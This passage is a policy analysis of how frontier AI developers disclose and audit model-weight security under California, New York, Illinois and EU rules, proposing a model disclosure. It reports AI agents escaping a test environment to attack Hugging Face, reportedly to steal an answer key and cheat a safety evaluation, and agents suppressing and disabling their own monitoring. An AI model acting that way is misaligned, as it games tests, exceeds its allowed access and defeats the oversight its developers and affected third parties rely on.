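Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask to see the report, the act still lets the developer redact it. But the act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

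The audit tests whether the developer does what its framework says. The act doesn't require anyone to try to steal the weights. It gives the auditor access to "materials", which clearly includes documents but may not include a login to the live systems. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the *safety* of frontier models, who may understand how models misbehave but know little about how intruders get into networks. If a framework promises regular attacks by an outside team, the auditor should check that the team carried them out. The auditor needs to consider whether the attacks succeeded only if the framework also promises a result.

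The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. A change of auditor soon after a critical report would be a reason to suspect this.

Even with these limits, the audit should give readers better information about weight security in all three states. If a developer publishes one framework for California, New York and Illinois, the auditor will be checking the same text that the other two states rely on. The description of methods may be the most useful part of the published report, because it should show whether the auditor examined access records or only read the company's policies.

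### An audit of "industry-standard" protection

A hypothetical developer's framework says only this about weight security: "We protect unreleased model weights with industry-standard measures." About 800 employees can copy the weights. The developer encrypts the files, logs access and hires outside testers once a year, but it has no insider threat programme and no limit on outgoing data.

The auditor should first check whether that sentence counts as a description. The act requires the developer to describe how it approaches its cybersecurity practices, and the sentence doesn't mention any practice. A strict auditor could report this as a material deviation, while a lenient one could accept it because describing how a developer "approaches" its practices requires so little detail.

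To check whether the sentence is true, the auditor needs to know which standard it refers to. The part of the framework on national and international standards may identify it. If that part lists ISO 27001, the auditor can check the certificate and its scope. If it lists nothing, the auditor has to choose between the usual practices of software companies, those of other AI developers, and the recommendations of experts such as those at RAND. In 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier AI companies were just finishing SL2, a level at which the whole development team may have access to the weights. Access for 800 people may therefore be quite normal among AI developers, and an auditor who uses their practices as the standard could reasonably conclude that the company has substantially complied.

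If the same company had claimed SL3 on the same facts, the auditor would have to report that 800 people can copy the weights, whereas RAND suggests 20, and that the insider threat programme is missing. The report would also give the company's reasons and recommend fixes, and the attorney general would get a copy.

The company's weights are equally easy to steal whether its framework is vague or informative, but only the more informative framework leads to a bad audit. Until a rule requires a minimum level of detail, compliance audits give developers another reason to stay vague. New York encourages detail by requiring a description "in detail", but it doesn't require an audit. How reassuring a clean audit report is therefore depends on what the developer promised in its framework.

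### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 establish

OpenAI's framework cites SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which can be useful evidence that a company manages its security in an orderly way. Neither was designed to show which attackers the company can stop.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm checks a company's description of a system and its controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year, so it is much better evidence. Companies normally show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. The report may list exceptions, which are cases where a control failed, and a company with several exceptions can still truthfully say that it has a SOC 2 report.

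ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation assesses its own risks, decides how to handle each, and lists which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and why it leaves out any others. A certificate lasts three years, with checks in between. The standard permits accepting a risk, so a developer could record that a foreign intelligence service might steal its weights, decide that stopping this would cost too much, and still earn the certificate.

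Neither scheme specifies a class of attacker to defend against, limits how much data may leave or caps how many people can read the weights, unless the company adds these requirements itself. Checking by samples is another weakness, because a single improper login can be enough for a thief to steal the weights. If 2% of a company's grants of access to the weights lacked proper approval, an auditor who examined 25 grants at random would have about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong.

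Besides the scope, a reader should check whether the SOC 2 report is Type 2 and whether the accountants found exceptions. With that information, a certificate can support a claim that a developer follows good general practice, which is roughly what SL2 requires. It can't by itself support a claim to meet SL3, which depends on measures that neither scheme prescribes.

### Complaints about developers' frameworks

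The main public accusations under SB 53 so far have concerned parts of developers' frameworks other than weight security. The closest dispute was the forum post accusing Anthropic of falling short of its own security standard, but that was a public argument rather than a complaint to a regulator.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that the model had reached the "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. The attorney general's office would not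 confirm or deny an investigation.

Whoever was right, the episode shows how unclear wording protects the developer that wrote it, because OpenAI could explain what it had meant once the meaning began to matter. Phrases in the security section of its newer framework, such as "approval by more than one person", also leave OpenAI room to interpret them later.

In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). It said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. Outsiders can check this kind of accusation by looking for the document, but they cannot see whether two people approved each export of the weights. This may be one reason watchdogs have concentrated on other promises.

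California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but the first page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. These older laws allow the state to ask for more than a civil penalty, which is all SB 53 provides. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct at issue. A state that finds a developer has made a false statement about weight security might well sue under similar general laws too.

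### The Hugging Face attack as a test of OpenAI's description

The lawsuit arose from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. This was a failure to contain agents, not a theft of weights, but some of the same protections are supposed to prevent both. OpenAI had published its framework less than two months earlier.

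The framework says that OpenAI runs models in isolated environments, with outgoing connections restricted by default. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, says that hundreds of agents reached the public internet and took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. A letter to OpenAI from a group of state attorneys general, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), says the agents were trying to steal an answer key to cheat on a safety evaluation. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were outside the test environment, despite assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

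No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said that since the incident OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

The attack doesn't prove that the sentence about isolated environments was false. "Restricted by default" describes how OpenAI configures its connections, and connections configured that way can still have a vulnerability. A promise that nothing could get out would have been false. For someone worried about theft, the delay in noticing is at least as important as the vulnerability. A thief with an equally unnoticed connection could have sent out a 2-terabyte model in two and a half days at about 74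 megabits a second, an ordinary home broadband speed. The thief would first have needed access to the weights file, which OpenAI protects separately, and none of these accounts suggests that the agents had that access.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, and Bonta told Cheng (*Rob Bonta*, 2026) that it was looking closely at Anthropic. SB 53 itself was of little help because it did not cover the attack, according to Pho (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

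In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta's complaint also mentions this. The framework lists continuous monitoring among the protections for unreleased weights. The agents may have interfered with a different system from the one that monitors the weights, but if an agent could switch off its own monitoring, an intruder using that agent's permissions might have been able to do the same.

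These incidents should affect how much weight a reader gives to OpenAI's text. Its framework only just supported SL2, with five points, one of them for responding to incidents at all hours. OpenAI took days to learn of an attack from its own systems, and a reader who halves that point as a result gets 4.5 points and a floor of SL1. OpenAI's tighter isolation and monitoring since August supports restoring the half point, but the October disclosure is a reason to wait until someone outside the company has tested those changes.

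## Writing a disclosure that states a level without helping attackers

A developer can't tell the public how well it guards its weights without also telling thieves. Business groups raised this concern about SB 53, and it may partly explain why published frameworks are so vague. A useful disclosure has to state which attackers the developer can stop and leave out anything that would make an attack easier.

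### What thieves could learn

A thief usually has to study a target for weeks or months, and published details shorten that work. If a framework reveals how much data each researcher can take out, for example, a thief knows to keep the data taken through each hijacked account just under the limit. Some defences, such as a decoy file that alerts the security team when opened, work only while they are secret.

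Disclosing a low level carries a separate risk, because a thief can choose between companies. For example, suppose four developers have equally good models, two at SL2 and two at SL3, and a criminal gang can make only one attempt. If the gang has an 80% chance of success against SL2 and a 10% chance against SL3, picking a target at random gives it a 45% chance overall. If all four companies publish their levels, it can pick one at SL2 and raise its chance to 80%.

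An intelligence agency gains much less from the announcement. It can probe the companies' networks, question former employees or rely on spies it already has, as China does in *AI 2027*. An amateur also gains little, because SL2 should stop amateurs. The thieves who benefit most are those in RAND's third class, such as criminal gangs and industrial spies, who could break into a company at SL2 but can't easily check several targets first. So the announcement is risky mainly for a developer that hasn't reached SL3. An intelligence agency wouldn't be surprised to read that it could probably break into a developer at SL3.

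Naming a level also reveals far less than listing controls. There are only five levels, whereas the 24 measures used above to score frameworks could be present or absent in nearly 17 million combinations. A level doesn't show which measures are missing, which is what a thief most wants to know. Anyone can look up what SL3 involves in RAND's report, but the report doesn't reveal which supplier a company uses or which of its servers are out of date.

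Testers at RAND's SL3 have the code and employee logins, so a system that passes should withstand an attacker who knows much more than its security level. If disclosing that level would endanger the weights, the developer probably hasn't reached it.

Staying silent may not hide a low level for long. Once the well-protected developers publish their levels, customers and thieves alike will suspect that the others have low ones. Economists call this unravelling. A rule could give a developer below SL3 some time to improve before it has to publish. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. Moving up a security level takes longer, about a year in Dean's forecast, so a single grace period of 12 months seems reasonable. If developers could renew it, the worst-protected ones would never have to publish.

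### What to publish, what to file and what to keep

| Item | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target level, level reached and date | Public | Readers need it, and it gives away little |
| Attackers the developer doesn't expect to stop | Public | The most capable ones can find out anyway |
| Kinds of model and copy covered | Public | A thief doesn't learn where the copies are |
| Number of people who can copy the weights | Public, as a range | "Under 20" is enough to compare with RAND's cap |
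| Name of the assessor and type of test | Public | Readers can judge how independent the test was |
| Exact limits on outgoing data | Confidential filing | A thief could stay just below them |
| Missing measures and the dates for adding them | Confidential filing | They show the easiest way in |
| Successful break-ins by testers | Confidential filing until fixed | Others could repeat them |
| Thefts in which nobody was hurt | Confidential filing, immediately | Officials could warn other developers |
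| Names of staff with access, network plans, software versions, alarm settings, decoys | Inside the company | Officials don't need copies to judge the level |

The confidential filing also creates a risk, because a state agency that held a list of every developer's missing measures would be a very attractive target, and its own security might be no better than SL2. Illinois lets developers require their auditors to read sensitive documents on company premises, and a state could have its officials read them there too. The state would then hold only a short summary and a record that someone had checked the rest.

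Sharing the filings between states would save officials work but create more copies of them. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential AI safety reports. That could work well for warnings about a theft, which are more useful when other states receive them quickly, but lists of missing security measures should probably stay in one place.

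### A model disclosure

An invented developer could publish this statement as the weight security part of its framework:

> 1. **Target.** We aim to protect the weights described below at SL4 by 31 December 2028.
> 2. **Level reached.** On 1 February 2027 our protection met SL3, under both the definition and the benchmark in RAND's 2024 report. We lack two of the benchmark's measures and use substitutes. Fewer than 20 people can copy the weights.
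> 3. **Models covered.** This statement covers every model we have trained with more than 10^25 operations and not published for download. It includes models that only our staff use, checkpoints, smaller models distilled from these, and copies on other companies' servers. It doesn't cover our research methods.
> 4. **Attackers excluded.** We don't expect to stop an operation by a leading intelligence agency, or one of our employees working for such an agency.
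> 5. **Assessor.** An outside firm, [name], attacked our systems for eight weeks ending on 15 January 2027. It had our code, employee logins and AI models with their safeguards off. It obtained no weights. We chose and paid the firm.
> 6. **Withheld.** We have left out the two missing measures, our limits on outgoing data and the firm's methods, because a thief could use them. State officials have read the full assessment at our offices.
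> 7. **Changes.** If our level falls, we will publish a correction within 30 days.

Each line lets a reader draw a conclusion, and most of them give an investigator something to check:

| Line | What a reader can conclude | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The developer thinks it needs protection from intelligence agencies and doesn't have it yet | The date passes with no progress |
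| Level reached | On that date, the weights were probably safe from criminal gangs and from employees acting for themselves | An investigator finds hundreds of people who can copy the weights |
| Models covered | The protection extends to research models and unfinished ones | Someone finds a checkpoint on an unguarded server |
| Attackers excluded | A determined state could probably take the weights | Very little, since it is an admission |
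| Assessor | Capable people tried to steal the weights and failed, but the developer selected them | The firm's own report differs |
| Withheld | There are gaps, and officials know what they are | Officials never saw the assessment |
| Changes | If there is no correction, the level should still hold | The level fell and the developer published nothing |

The procedure used for the real frameworks gives this statement a floor and a ceiling of SL3. It gives OpenAI's much longer description a range from SL2 to SL4. The invented developer has also told thieves less about its controls than OpenAI has, because it doesn't mention encryption, logging or how staff log in.

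This wording should also be easier for the company's lawyers to approve. "Our protection met SL3 on 1 February" is a statement about a past date. If the developer had reasonable grounds for it, the exception for good-faith statements should apply even if it turns out to be wrong. "We will maintain SL3" would be a promise, and the duty to comply with the framework has no good-faith exception. Line 7 is the only firm promise, and the developer can easily keep it.

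Developers should not add a probability, such as Dean's 95% chance of stopping an attacker, because nobody would have run enough tests to confirm it. The dates are more useful, because a reader in 2028 who found only this statement would know that the last test took place before a year's worth of new AI models became available to attackers.

### Four ways a rule could require it

Developers could publish such a statement now. If they don't, a state could require one in several ways, which differ in how much the public learns and in whether they improve security or only make developers describe it.

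| Rule | What the public learns | Effect on security | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public level | The developer's own view of its level | Developers may improve to avoid embarrassment | Developers can overrate themselves |
| Confidential report to the state | Little or nothing | Officials can press weak developers in private | Officials need expertise and the power to act |
| Minimum level | Every developer should be at least that secure | Weak developers must improve | Nobody has agreed on how to test the upper levels |
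| Auditor's public verdict | An outsider's view of the level | Similar to a public level, with less room to overrate | Few auditors are qualified, and developers may choose lenient ones |

Only a minimum level of security directly obliges a developer to protect its weights better. The Illinois act's clause on weights sets no minimum, and requires a developer only to describe its approach and then follow it. Some people think the states already have a minimum. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, describes the Illinois act as requiring developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access.

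A minimum of SL5 would be pointless while nobody can reach it, and RAND's experts disagreed too much about SL4 for its benchmark to become law. SL3 is a more realistic minimum. The best combination for the public would be a stated level and a verdict from a state-assigned auditor, with any missing security measures listed in a confidential filing.

### How the European Union does it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines some of these methods. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

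Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter must define a "security goal" that specifies which attackers their measures should stop. The goal must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The three US state laws have no such requirement. The code does not require any of RAND's levels, though a draft from March 2025 called for at least SL3 or an equivalent. The final text mentions the RAND report as an example of outside guidance that companies can compare their measures against.

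Most of the resulting information is confidential. Companies give the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework and a report on each model. The report covers the security goal, the measures and how they meet the goal. The public gets a summary at most, without the sensitive details. The code also requires companies to report exfiltration of weights to the AI Office within five days. This applies even if no one is hurt, so a developer would have to tell the AI Office about a theft that it could keep from California's officials.

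The code shows that regulators can ask which attackers a company expects to stop without specifying its controls, but the public may see little of the answer. OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its public summary for the code, doesn't name a class of outside attacker. If OpenAI has defined a security goal, the definition must be in something the public can't read. Google was more open, and the attackers it names for level 2+ are close to those listed in the code.

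### What the states could change

New York could act without a new law. The Department of Financial Services office that administers the RAISE Act could use its rulemaking power under section 1429 to make every large developer publish its level, the attackers it excludes and the date of its last outside test. A regulation is also easier to revise than a statute if RAND changes its levels. But this power covers only reporting and publication, so the office probably couldn't use it to require a minimum level.

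California has not yet settled how detailed frameworks should be. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists this among the choices that will shape the state's handling of AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as an attempt to gather evidence by trusting companies to design their own precautions and then verifying what they say. On that view, a security section that names no attacker fails the law's basic purpose, because it contains hardly anything to verify. The report has no legal force, but one of its writers now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential reports.

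OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined those incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A spy's theft of OpenAI's own weights would not meet that definition. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around internal controls. Some of those protections would hinder human thieves too, but Constantin doesn't report any request for developers to disclose more about theft.

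#### Independent verification in California

Governor Newsom went further in September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed officials to study whether independent organisations should verify developers' frameworks and whether they should work inside the companies. The order also set a deadline of 1 May 2027 for publishing the criteria these organisations must meet, under a law Newsom had signed earlier that month. The verifiers may be able to judge weight security if the criteria require experience of breaking into well-defended networks, but California will repeat the weakness in Illinois's audit if they require only knowledge of how models misbehave.

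The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for the state rather than the companies to set baseline standards, and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This could lead to a minimum security level if officials include weight protection in the baseline. The announcement focuses on other dangers, especially models that escape control or design their own successors.

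#### AB 1 and SB 27

California legislators introduced two bills on 7 December to carry out these ideas. Attorney General Rob Bonta and the state's Department of Justice are co-sponsoring both. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign them.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of AB 1 by its author, doesn't mention weight security. The bill could still affect it in several ways:

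- Evaluators assigned by the state would work inside large developers. They could see whether two people really approve each export of weights, and the developer couldn't replace them with friendlier ones.
- Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. If AB 1 keeps SB 53's definition of that risk, the assessment should cover theft.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information relevant to a critical safety incident.
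- The computing threshold would fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a reading of both bills. Developers would then have to describe how they protect some smaller models, including distilled ones, that they can leave out today.

AB 1 would also shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours and make the kinds of loss of control that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 reportable. Those kinds don't include theft by people. Unless the final text also removes the injury condition for stolen weights, a developer could still choose not to report a theft that injured no one.

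SB 27 is mainly about slowing AI development. Mowshowitz, who supports both bills, says it would limit the share of computing power used for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes the minimum as a share of computing power for reducing risk. That would help with monitoring, but it wouldn't do much for vetting staff, guarding buildings or designing tamper-proof hardware, which the upper security levels depend on.

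The delay could even make theft more attractive. A foreign state that stole a new model during the waiting period could use it for research immediately, while the developer would have to wait. But slower progress would also give companies more time to reach SL4 or SL5 before they have models that need that much security, and Dean's forecast suggests they are short of time.

#### New York's RAISE Act 2.0

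StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a second New York bill would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limit companies' computing power. Licensing would let the state exclude auditors who know nothing about security. But if the audit only compares a company with its own framework, as in Illinois, a vague description of weight security will still pass. The audits would be much more useful if New York's regulators first used section 1429 to make developers state a level.

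### Objections to requiring a level

#### Cost

Disclosing a security level costs almost nothing, but reaching it is expensive. At $400,000 a year each, the security staff that RAND expects would cost nearly $10 million a year at SL3 and $40 million at SL4. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the current threshold for a large developer, that is about 2% and 8% of revenue, not counting hardware or buildings.

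AB 1 would instead count a developer as large if it spends over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. For a company just above that line, SL4's security staff would cost the equivalent of 40% of its research budget. This is a good argument against requiring every covered company to meet a single high minimum, but a much weaker one against disclosure, since a company that can't afford SL4 can truthfully report SL2 or SL3.

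#### Levels that age

RAND defined its levels in 2024, and AI models have since made attackers more capable. A law that required "SL3" without a date could end up requiring protection only against the weaker attackers of 2024. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises SB 53 as hard to update and argues that agencies should be able to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures. Letting an agency set the levels would solve part of the problem, but the agency should also require testers to use current AI models, so that each year's test reflects what attackers can do that year.

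#### Box-ticking

Companies may also put their effort into whatever the auditor counts. A developer could carry out RAND's SL3 measures badly and still report SL3, or it could neglect the security of its research methods. To address the first problem, Line 2 of the model disclosure refers to the definition as well as the benchmark, so a developer that has all the measures but couldn't stop a criminal gang would be making a false statement if it reported SL3. An attack by capable testers is also harder to fake than a checklist. Neither remedy will work without enough skilled assessors. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers who want mandatory AI audits are still learning what the job involves and where it can go wrong.

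#### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override state laws, which gives companies reason to hesitate before building a compliance programme that might not last. An override looked less likely in December 2026 than it had a year earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which would pre-empt stronger state laws. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies and hold models to government standards, which could include security. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

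Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is more than a year before Illinois requires an outside auditor. A developer could ask its auditor to assess its weight security level too, and could use the same assessment in a state framework, a federal filing and its report to the EU.
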